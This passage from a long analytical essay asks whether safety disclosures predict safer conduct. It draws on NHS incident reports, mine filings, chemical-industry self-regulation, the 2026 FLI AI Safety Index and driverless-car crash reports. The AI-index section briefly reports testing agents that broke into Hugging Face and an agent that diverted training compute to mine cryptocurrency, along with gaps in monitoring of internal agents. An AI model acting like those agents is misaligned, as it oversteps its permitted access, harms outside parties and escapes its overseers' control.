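Hospital incident reports raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. England's National Health Service (NHS) set up a national database in 2003 and encouraged staff to report anything that harmed a patient or could have. Regulators have used hospitals' reporting rates to judge their safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the rates are suitable for that purpose.

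The study covers 5.9 million reports from 148 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. The researchers compared each trust's 2011 rate of reports per 100 admissions (median 5.9) with several other measures. One was a mortality index, which divides the number of deaths by the number expected from the patients' ages and illnesses. Others came from a survey answered by a median of 399 staff per trust.

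| Measure | Rank correlation with reporting rate | Probability of one this strong by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality index | −0.01 | 0.91 |
| Patients' rating of their care | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Legal claims per bed | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | under 0.01 |
| Trust tells staff about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |

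Trusts that reported more had neither higher nor lower death rates. With 148 trusts, the true correlation probably lies between about −0.17 and 0.15, so a strong link in either direction is unlikely. Studies of a dozen AI developers would leave a much wider range of plausible correlations. But most hospital deaths are not caused by mistakes, so the mortality index could miss a real difference in avoidable deaths.

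Hutchinson and colleagues had also found no link between high reporting rates and poor outcomes in a 2009 study of the database's early years. According to Howell and colleagues, they attributed this to the small number of reports. By 2013 staff were filing over a million reports a year, and there was still no link.

Reports were more common where staff said in the survey that their trust encouraged reporting, and less common where they said it punished people. The reporting rate had no detectable correlation with whether staff had recently seen an incident. These correlations are weak (a correlation of 0.26 explains only 7% of the variation), and the gap between 0.26 and 0.09 could be due to chance. Even so, this is the pattern one would expect if a raw count of reports mainly measured willingness to report.

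The growth of the database supports the same conclusion. Hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. This increase does not mean that English hospitals had become dozens of times more dangerous.

Reports of serious harm may be a better indicator of danger than the total number of reports. Reported deaths had a correlation of 0.16 with the mortality index, which is borderline statistically significant. Trusts with more legal claims per bed also reported more incidents that caused harm, after the researchers allowed for staffing and other characteristics. About 70% of all reports concerned incidents that harmed nobody, and including these in a total may obscure the pattern in the rest. An AI incident count that mixed near misses with injuries would have the same weakness.

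According to the paper's abstract, trusts with more incident reports had fewer claims. But its tables show no statistically significant link between claims and incident reports overall, and a positive link between claims and reports of harm.

The record also depends on who reports incidents. Doctors had three times the odds of other staff of reporting a death, while pharmacies were the most likely place for an incident that caused no harm to be reported. If a trust persuaded its pharmacists to report more, it would appear to have more incidents and a smaller share of harmful ones, even though its patients' care had not changed.

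Legal duties also affect how many incidents are reported. In June 2010, the NHS made it compulsory to report deaths from safety incidents but left reports of less serious incidents voluntary. *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England* compares the quarter in which the rule began with the same quarter two years later. Reported deaths rose from 698 to 912, or 30%, while all incident reports rose by 17%. The extra rise in reported deaths may reflect better compliance with the new rule, so it doesn't show that safety declined.

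Reporting alone does not seem to have made hospitals safer. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* notes that NHS staff had filed over 4 million reports, more than three times as many as the American aviation reporting system had collected since 1976. Yet long-term studies found little evidence that care had improved. Hospitals may have failed to fix some of the problems that staff reported.

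### Why AI is harder to check

The FDA can demand a company's failed trials because the company can't sell the drug without FDA approval. It can also attach conditions to an approval. Companies completed the further studies they had promised or the FDA had required for nearly nine in ten drugs with such conditions, according to RAPS's *Study* (2026). California, New York and the European Union make large AI developers publish or submit documents, but developers don't need their approval before releasing a general-purpose model. A developer that leaves out a failed test therefore risks a penalty if somebody finds out, rather than the right to sell its product, as a drug company would if it left a failed trial out of its application.

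A drug trial also tests a narrow claim, such as that 40 mg a day relieves depression better than a placebo. A chatbot has no fixed dose. One person may use it for a minute to check a spelling, and another may confide in it every night for a year. The developer may also change the model during that time. Researchers could run a controlled trial of one use, but the result might not apply to other uses or to the next version.

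A large drug trial would be hard to run in secret because it involves so many patients (a median of about 440 in the newer antidepressant trials), but an AI developer can repeat a test overnight. Birch, the imaginary developer with a limit of 3 test networks out of 20, could privately try fifty versions of its test and then register the one its model had passed. A registry of AI tests would therefore need to record every run, and someone outside the company would need to be able to check that the record was complete.

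Hospital researchers also know how many patients each hospital admits, and deaths enter official statistics even if nobody files an incident report. Researchers who compare AI developers usually have neither kind of figure.

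## Evidence from mines, chemical plants and environmental reports

Researchers know how many hours American miners work and how many get hurt, and they have yearly figures on toxic emissions from chemical plants. They can therefore test whether companies that publish safety records, adopt codes of practice or admit violations go on to do less harm.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law that requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) says these records must cover certain violations and orders, the related fines and legal actions, and deaths. An owner must also file a notice within four business days if an inspector orders miners out of an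 area because of imminent danger.

The law revealed almost nothing new, because the federal mine safety agency had published the same records on its website since 2000. But the website listed mines one at a time, often under a subsidiary's name. An investor had to trace the Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming through a joint venture and two other companies to connect it with Berkshire Hathaway. Berkshire's annual report for 2014 listed the underground mine's 47 serious violations, one imminent danger order and $219,000 in proposed fines on one line.

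Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, tested whether the change made mines safer. They compared the change in safety at mines belonging to the 151 companies the law covered with the change at exempt mines, whose owners did not file with the SEC. They needed the exempt mines for comparison because mines were getting safer anyway.

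Suppose injuries fell from 2 to 1.6 per 200,000 hours of work at exempt mines, and from 2 to 1.4 at mines under the new rule. Without the rule, the second group would presumably have reached 1.6 as well, so the rule's effect is the further fall from 1.6 to 1.4, or 12.5%.

Christensen and colleagues estimated that the injury rate fell by 13%, using data from about 10,500 mines between 2002 and 2013. They counted only injuries that killed a miner, caused permanent disability or kept someone off work for at least a week, because owners can more easily leave out minor ones. At the average injury rate, a 13% fall means about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 full-time miners. Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11%. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017), reached the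 same conclusions.

Minor violations fell too, which suggests that inspectors had not simply started recording serious violations as minor ones because only serious ones would appear in a company's filings. The two groups of mines had also followed similar trends before 2010, and had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that applied to both and also followed a disaster. Coal mines under the new rule produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work than the comparison would predict, which cost their owners about 0.9% of revenue. This suggests that the mines changed how they worked, not just how they kept records.

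Investors may have supplied part of the pressure. Before the law, only the agency's website reported imminent danger orders, and share prices hardly moved in the five days after one. Once the law required companies to file notices of these orders, prices fell by an average of 0.7%. They fell by about 2% after a company's first notice and by much less after later ones. These differences are only weakly significant, and three quarters of the companies never had to file a notice. Christensen and colleagues could not measure other pressures, such as managers' embarrassment at having to sign off on a bad record.

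The main difficulty is that companies with listed shares may run mines differently from private owners. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 coal mines and found that safety got worse when a mine came under listed ownership. Violations with a low probability of causing an accident rose by nearly 57%, deaths rose sharply, and miners produced 13% more coal per hour. All these changes occurred when coal prices were falling, perhaps because managers were under pressure to protect profits.

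If public owners respond to coal prices in this way, exempt mines don't show exactly what the other mines would have done without the law. The law's benefit would look too small if coal prices fell after 2010 and too large if they rose. Christensen and colleagues checked for the effects of share and credit markets, but these are not the same as coal prices.

Even if the 13% is accurate, it is evidence about disclosing outcomes, not policies. Every owner reports the same kinds of figures, which come from inspectors' records, and must include violations too small to matter to investors. An owner can't improve those figures by writing more precisely, as a developer can improve its safety framework without changing anything else. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a rule requiring each developer to list, under its own name, every incident that a regulator had recorded, but California's yearly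 summaries of incident reports will leave the names out.

### A safety code without penalties

The American chemical industry relied on policies instead. Its trade association created the Responsible Care programme in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and public opinion turned against chemical companies. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices.

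The codes covered companies' practices rather than their results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

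In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Plants had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of the most toxic ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the amount expected from a plant of its size and type.

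In 1990, companies with unusually high emissions were more likely to be members of the programme. A customer who assumed that a member was cleaner than similar non-members would therefore have been wrong more often than right. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but non-members accounted for most of the acceleration in those cuts after 1990.

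King and Lenox are cautious about whether membership slowed companies' improvement. The gap was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for lasting differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than others in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not make its members improve faster. This fits decoupling, in which a company displays a policy without acting on it.

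Companies also choose whether to join self-regulation programs, and those that expect trouble may have the most to gain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) accounted for this in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, which studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted membership using factors that should not directly affect the plant under study, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. For example, problems at a company's plant in Texas might lead it to join without changing emissions at its plant in Ohio. If the Ohio plant's emissions then differ from those of similar plants elsewhere, membership is more likely to be the cause.

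Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) group that study with King and Lenox's as evidence that such programmes can be counterproductive, but they also cite studies that found other voluntary programmes quite effective. The results also depend on which outcome is measured. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that Responsible Care helped reduce accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members may have worked harder to prevent explosions, which stop production and can kill their own staff, than to reduce routine emissions. A single safety score for each company would hide this difference.

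### Adding outside checks

By 2002, the chemical industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and introduced a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In 2005 the industry required every member of Responsible Care to obtain outside certification.

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines accidents at 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010, comparing members' plants with similar plants outside the programme before and after the 2005 certification rule. This design is better suited to measuring the effect of certification than comparing members with non-members in a single period. But the rule followed soon after the other reforms, so their effects are hard to separate. Severe accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement is hard to detect even with this many plants.

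King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's finding that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, greatly reduced the risk of accidents at American nuclear plants. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators were also fewer than chemical companies and competed less, so the threat of a shutdown may not be the only reason for the institute's success. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who understand the work and have no stake in protecting the company.

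### Plants that report their own violations

Under a 1995 policy, the EPA reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked whether these companies go on to behave better.

Plants choose whether to report their own violations. Those that do may have better managers, or may expect an inspector to find the problem soon. Toffel and Short therefore compared them with plants that had similar histories but had not reported, and measured how each group changed. For example, a plant that reports a third violation is fairly compared with a plant that also has about two past violations but did not report.

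Researchers found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and their environmental performance. This is some of the best evidence that candour goes with safer conduct. But such a comparison can account only for differences that researchers can observe. A new plant manager might both report an old violation and replace a leaking valve, in which case the report would be a sign of the improvement but not its cause.

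In a 2008 version of the paper, Toffel and Short found that abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less common at self-policing plants. They found strong evidence of this at plants with clean past records, but no such improvement at plants with worse ones. An admission was therefore most informative when the plant already had a good record, and a reader who relied on admissions alone would have trusted some plants too much.

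The EPA also scrutinised self-policing plants less closely. Inspectors who visit half as often will find fewer violations even if a plant's conduct stays the same. The fall in toxic releases is more convincing than a fall in recorded violations because it depends less on inspectors.

Most of what companies admitted was also minor. *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* cites a study by Pfaff and Sanchirico of all the cases under the EPA's policy from 1994 to 1999, in which more than 90% of the disclosed violations concerned reporting or record-keeping. A company loses much less by admitting that it filed a form late than by admitting that it poisoned a river. Birch, the imaginary AI developer, admitted releasing a model that exceeded the company's own safety limit, which is closer to the more serious admission. The EPA's records contain few admissions that serious, so they are weak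 evidence about what happens after one.

### Why studies of environmental reports disagree

Companies can also choose how much to write about their effect on the environment. Economic theory suggests that clean companies will write more, because they have good news to reveal. Legitimacy theory suggests instead that polluters will write more, because they need to repair their reputations.

Studies disagree on whether companies with better environmental performance disclose more. *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) studied 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries and found that better performers disclosed more. Patten (2002) had found the reverse, and *The relationship between sustainability performance and sustainability disclosure* cites that study as support for legitimacy theory.

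Part of the explanation is what each researcher counts. A hard item is a fact that an outsider could check, such as the tonnes of a chemical that a plant released. A soft claim is one that any company could make, such as a commitment to protect the planet. Suppose a clean company and a polluter publish these items:

| | Clean company | Polluter |
|---|---|---|
| Hard items | 6 | 2 |
| Soft claims | 2 | 9 |
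| Total | 8 | 11 |

Polluters disclose more than clean companies if a researcher counts every item in their reports, but less if the researcher counts only hard items such as emissions figures. A polluter can easily copy a clean company's soft claims, but it can't publish the same emissions figures without lying.

Clarkson and colleagues designed an index that gives most of its weight to hard items. They also left out compulsory disclosures. This matters because the law may require a polluter to describe its lawsuits and clean-up costs, which would lengthen its report even if it volunteered nothing. They still found some patterns that fitted legitimacy theory better than the economic explanation. Some companies may publish a few hard figures and surround them with reassuring language.

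The two results are therefore less contradictory than they look, and both support giving little credit for general statements. But they concern companies that chose what to publish. Once raters reward particular figures, a polluter may publish the ones that make it look best, such as emissions per dollar of sales, which can fall when its prices rise even if its emissions don't.

### Vague and precise climate pledges

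Studies of climate pledges test specificity more directly. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, analysed 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020 by companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in rich countries. They trained a language model to find passages that contained climate commitments and to sort these into precise and imprecise ones. In its simplest form, their measure is

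cheap talk = imprecise commitments ÷ all commitments

A company that makes ten commitments, seven of them imprecise, scores 0.7. "We aim to reduce our footprint" would count as imprecise, while "We will cut emissions from our factories by 30% between 2019 and 2030" would count as precise. Unlike Hope and colleagues' software, this measure depends only on how precise the promises are, so a company could not lower its score by mentioning where its offices are.

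Companies that scored higher on "cheap talk", meaning that their promises were less precise, had faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. This finding supports the raters' assumption more directly than the other environmental studies do, because the score measures precision and the data on outcomes come from other sources.

This is still only a correlation. A company that is building new factories will have rising emissions, and it may also avoid precise pledges because its plans keep changing. News coverage is a weaker outcome than emissions because journalists and campaigners may criticise a company for making vague pledges. The pledges would then cause some of the bad news they seem to predict.

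The measure also ignores how much a company promises. A pledge to cut emissions by 1% by 2050 is precise but almost worthless. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), a study of 828 American listed companies, scores how ambitious a company's targets are separately from how specific its language is. A rater of AI safety frameworks could do the same, but would need more technical knowledge to judge whether a threshold is strict than to check whether it contains a number.

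Cheap talk became more common as more companies wrote about the climate. The cheap talk index rose by nearly 80%, according to Altiorem's *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*. Bingler and colleagues found less cheap talk where investors put pressure on particular companies, but voluntary reporting schemes did not have the same effect. An earlier study by Bingler, Kraus and Leippold concluded that companies' public support for the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, which had recommended what companies should report, was mostly cheap talk. It also found that these companies chose to report mainly climate information that mattered little to their business.

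Investors who meet a company's managers can ask why a target has no date, and can sell their shares or vote against the directors if the answer is poor. A reporting scheme that accepts any answer gives managers less reason to be precise. This may also explain why Responsible Care, with its long list of practices and self-assessments, did so little to reduce pollution.

### The Nimrod safety case

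Detailed documents can fail even when there is a formal check. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the aerospace company BAE Systems had written the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, had been the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave, a lawyer whom the government had asked to investigate, concluded that the accident was avoidable and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers" (quoted in *Normalisation of deviance*, London Review of Books).

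The safety case was supposed to identify each hazard, assess it and show how engineers had dealt with it. But BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", with some hazards in both groups, according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Someone who counted the hazards on the list without checking what had happened to each one would have thought the work thorough, when much of it was unfinished.

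Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look hard for dangers, and the independent adviser did not make up for their lack of scrutiny. The long run without an accident was weak evidence that the risk was low. The same is true of rare AI catastrophes, so an AI developer could make the same mistake if its earlier models had caused no disaster.

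The Nimrod is a single example, and investigators studied its safety case closely because the aircraft was lost. They seldom examine the safety cases of aircraft that never crash, so the review can't show how often detailed documents are wrong, or whether aircraft with vaguer ones are more dangerous. It does show that naming an independent adviser is not enough to prevent errors, because QinetiQ was involved and the errors remained.

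Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that would be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. An AI developer that followed this advice might write a short list of its worst unsolved problems, and would probably score lower on a detailed checklist than a competitor that described all its procedures.

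## Comparing developers' answers with their records

Mines and drug trials are easier to study than AI because someone other than the company keeps the record. The nearest equivalent for AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies separately on how openly they share information and on the harm their products do now.

For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. The institute's staff gave them evidence on 37 indicators, gathered up to June 3, 2026. The experts could weigh the indicators as they liked, and some didn't grade every area. The institute averaged their grades and kept each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts disagreed as much as raters of safety frameworks do.

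The institute also sent each company 34 questions about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and emergency plans. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had replied to the previous survey.

### What the companies answered

The published replies show that the amount of detail reveals little by itself. One question asked which organisations, if any, with no financial or governance ties to the company had tested its best model before release. Meta and OpenAI each named eight organisations. The first on Meta's list was Scale AI, which the institute elsewhere describes as "Meta-backed". The next question asked how independent the testers were, and the published survey shows no answer from Meta.

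OpenAI did answer that question. Of the eight organizations it named, it listed only METR and the American and British governments' AI testing bodies as having no financial ties to it or commercial dependence on it. It also volunteered that METR had not directly evaluated the model, which leaves the two government bodies. Meta and OpenAI would have received the same score if only the number of names had been counted.

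Anthropic named one tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, and linked to its system cards for the rest. A rater who scored only the survey would call that answer vague, but one who followed the links might not.

Some of OpenAI's other answers were candid. For example, it said it had no written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind replied that it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments where this would help safety. Google DeepMind's answer sounds more responsible, but OpenAI's is clearer about what the company has promised.

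OpenAI also admitted that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff were using it widely. In July, a few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The admission and the attack both involved OpenAI's internal use of its models, although earlier outside tests might not have prevented the attack.

Another of OpenAI's answers was specific but incomplete. The company wrote that it monitored "all standard internal coding agent deployments" and described what the monitor could see. This answer may have been true, but it did not cover reinforcement learning runs, which METR later found OpenAI had not been monitoring.

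Companies also reported in the survey how far they had implemented their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". These are the companies' own judgements, and OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard. The evidence sheet for the experts listed Google DeepMind's framework as still in progress, which contradicts the company's answer. Another sheet described emergency plans at Alibaba Cloud, which never replied, in almost the same words as Z.ai's reply.

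The experts came closest to comparing answers with conduct when they assessed whistleblowing. They found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud did not match their policies. Meta described a policy that protects many kinds of people and concerns, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. The survey shows no answer from Meta to the question of whether companies' agreements could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns.

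### Openness and harm in the same index

The index grades companies on Information Sharing and on Current Harms, where a higher grade means less harm. The table ranks the nine companies on both. Companies with the same grade each get the average of the places they occupy, so the two tied for second and third each get 2.5.

| Company | Information Sharing | Rank | Current Harms | Rank | Squared gap |
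|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | 1 | B− | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | B− | 2.5 | C | 2.5 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | B− | 2.5 | C | 2.5 | 0 |
| Meta | D+ | 4 | D− | 6.5 | 6.25 |
| Z.ai | D | 6 | C− | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | 6 | C− | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| xAI | D | 6 | F | 8.5 | 6.25 |
| DeepSeek | D− | 8.5 | D− | 6.5 | 4 |
| Mistral | D− | 8.5 | F | 8.5 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to 21. Spearman's usual formula assumes that there are no ties, so a table with this many needs a fuller version:

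(A + B − D) ÷ (2 × √(A × B))

D is the sum of the squared gaps. A and B measure how spread out each set of ranks is, and each is the sum of the squared differences between the ranks and their average. A is 57 and B is 58, so the correlation is 94 ÷ 115, or 0.82, which supports the raters' assumption.

Most of that support comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which lead both lists in the same order. If we remove them and rank the other six again, the squared gaps still add up to 21, but A falls to 15 and B to 16. The correlation is then 10 ÷ 31, or 0.32, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in four. Among these six, Meta and xAI did worse on harm than on openness, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did better.

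The main problem with the full result is that the same panel gave both grades. An expert who thinks highly of Anthropic may mark it generously in every area, which psychologists call a halo effect. Chance is a smaller concern, since nine unrelated pairs of ranks would reach 0.82 less than one time in a hundred. Information Sharing correlates even more strongly with the other four areas: 0.98 with Safety Frameworks, 0.93 with Governance and Accountability, 0.92 with Risk Assessment and 0.84 with Existential Safety. Either a halo effect or companies that really are good or bad at everything would produce this pattern.

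Current Harms is also a poor measure of incidents. Four of its nine indicators are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for models. Three cover protection against tampering, labels on AI-made content and users' privacy, and one covers military work. Only one, new in this edition, covers major incidents and how the company responded. The experts graded the area as a whole, so there is no separate grade for incidents. One expert called the area "not a fully representative assessment of current harm."

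Information Sharing does not measure precision either. Its ten indicators include whether a company signed the European code, whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, what position it took on AI laws and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could improve its grade by signing documents without making its answers more specific.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. An expert who sees no evidence of a safeguard may mark a company down for secrecy in one area and for harm in the other. The two grades would then match even if the company had the safeguard.

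Both grades also describe the same period, so even if the experts had judged openness and harm perfectly, the grades would show only that the two were correlated by June 2026, not that one predicted the other.

### Why a count of incidents is no substitute

A simple alternative is to ignore the experts and count the incidents that the institute gave them as evidence. The institute describes five incidents for OpenAI, two each for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, and one for each of the other five companies. This count treats five related lawsuits over the chatbots of Character.AI, which has close ties to Google, as one incident.

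Ranking companies by fewest cases changes the correlation with Information Sharing from 0.82 to −0.52, so the more open companies look more dangerous. Counting the five lawsuits separately makes little difference (−0.55). With nine companies, chance could easily produce a correlation of this size, but the change of sign shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of outcome.

The counts are misleading, partly because the institute gives no usage figures. It is therefore unclear how much of OpenAI's total comes from having the most widely used chatbot.

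The cases also differ greatly in size. xAI and Mistral have one case each. xAI's Grok chatbot made about 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. In the other case, hackers stole Mistral's source code and training data. The theft is some evidence about Mistral's security but little evidence about whether its models hurt anyone.

Many of the cases against OpenAI and Google are allegations in lawsuits that no court has decided. Some other cases are public only because the company disclosed them. Alibaba Cloud's researchers described in a paper how an agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency during training. Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets.

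A case at OpenAI shows that a developer can follow a definite rule and still fail to prevent harm. According to the institute's evidence, employees reportedly flagged an account as an imminent danger months before its owner killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police, because it judged that the conversations fell short of its threshold of "a credible or imminent plan". It made the criteria more flexible after the shooting. A rater who credited OpenAI for having a threshold would have missed that it was too high.

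### How many companies a test would need

Better grades would not solve the shortage of companies. The number needed depends on the true correlation, r. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number is approximately

3 + (2.8 ÷ z)², where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Ronald Fisher's formula for z converts correlations to a scale where random error is about the same size whatever the true correlation.

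A researcher would need 29 companies to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and 85 to detect one of 0.3. About 12 companies publish safety frameworks. A study of 12 would have a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.73 or stronger, which would be remarkable for a link between what a company writes and the harm it does.

Comparing more developers would help only a little. The transparency index covers 13 companies, and the five that belong to the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle, from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If the developers with the most users all give similar answers, a researcher can learn little by comparing those answers, however much the developers' safety differs.

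Collecting more years of data from the same companies adds less information than collecting data from more companies, because a company's data tend to be similar from year to year. If 12 companies each supply three years of data, and the correlation between any two years within a company is 0.7, the 36 observations provide only about as much information as 36 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.7), or 15, independent ones.

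### What driverless cars can show

Driverless cars allow a fairer comparison in one respect, because American companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) whether or not a journalist notices them. Some also publish their mileage. But the three best-known companies have differed greatly in what they disclose.

Waymo publishes both its mileage and its crashes, so outsiders can recalculate its crash rates. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The result depends on which drivers count as comparable, because city streets are riskier per mile than motorways. It also depends on how many minor crashes people never report. Waymo has published enough data for critics to test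 these assumptions.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had also published crash figures that compared well with those of human drivers. On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA. It showed officials a video of the crash but did not point out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in 2024, and the company later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors then stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

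A scorer looking for names, times and places could have rated those first reports highly despite the omission. Officials discovered it because the car had cameras and they had a legal right to ask questions. An AI developer that left out the worst part of an incident might leave less evidence outside its own computers.

Tesla reports crashes but withholds much of what would explain them. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that a driver-assistance system, which a human must supervise, was engaged in each car. But Tesla blacked out the account of the crash, the software version and the area where the system was meant to operate from both reports, calling them confidential business information.

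Without those details, a reader can't tell whether the software stopped the car or whether a later version fixed the problem. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's "FSD Supervised" system in April 2026 and sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

Tesla also redacted accounts of later crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on one that killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three others. An engaged system did not necessarily cause the crash, and readers would need the redacted accounts to judge whether it did.

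NHTSA also asked Tesla 21 questions about the Cybercab, its purpose-built driverless taxi. Tesla answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information. The confidential answers may be excellent, but anyone who scored only the public ones would give Tesla zero and learn nothing about the car.

Tesla does not redact everything. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable summary of a driverless taxi's accident in Dallas in September 2026. The entry's title calls it a crash with a fixed object that led to a hospital visit. According to the summary, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care. One report doesn't establish a policy, but this one shows how much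 a short summary can change the meaning of a record.

The public figures are not enough to calculate a reliable crash rate for the Cybercab. In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) reports eight crashes in the service's first two months. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice about a complaint that Tesla's taxis speed in school zones, estimates that there are 1,000 of these taxis. But that figure includes ordinary Model Y cars as well as Cybercabs, and it doesn't show how many miles they drove.

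If all 1,000 were Cybercabs and each drove 150 miles a day for 60 days, they would have covered 9 million miles, and eight crashes would be 0.9 per million. If only 200 were Cybercabs and each drove 50 miles a day, they would have covered 600,000 miles, and the rate would be 13 per million, about 15 times as high. Even with exact mileage, a fleet whose true average for the period was anywhere from about 3 to 16 crashes could easily have had eight.

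We can't conclude from these three companies that candid developers are safer. Waymo is the most open and has a good record, Cruise misled regulators and had a serious crash, and too little is known about Tesla's record to rank it. Even if Tesla's record fit the pattern, the safety ranking would match the openness ranking by chance one time in six, because three companies can be ranked in six ways.

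Another problem is that Cruise gave its incomplete account after the crash, so nobody could have used it as a warning. Waymo may publish its rates because they are good, as Grossman's theory of disclosure predicts. Most of Tesla's fatal cases involve cars with a human driver, so they are a poor comparison with Waymo's driverless cars.

The cars provide better evidence that disclosure makes safety easier to check. Outsiders can use Waymo's own figures to dispute its claim, but they can't do the same for the Cybercab.

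### A better test

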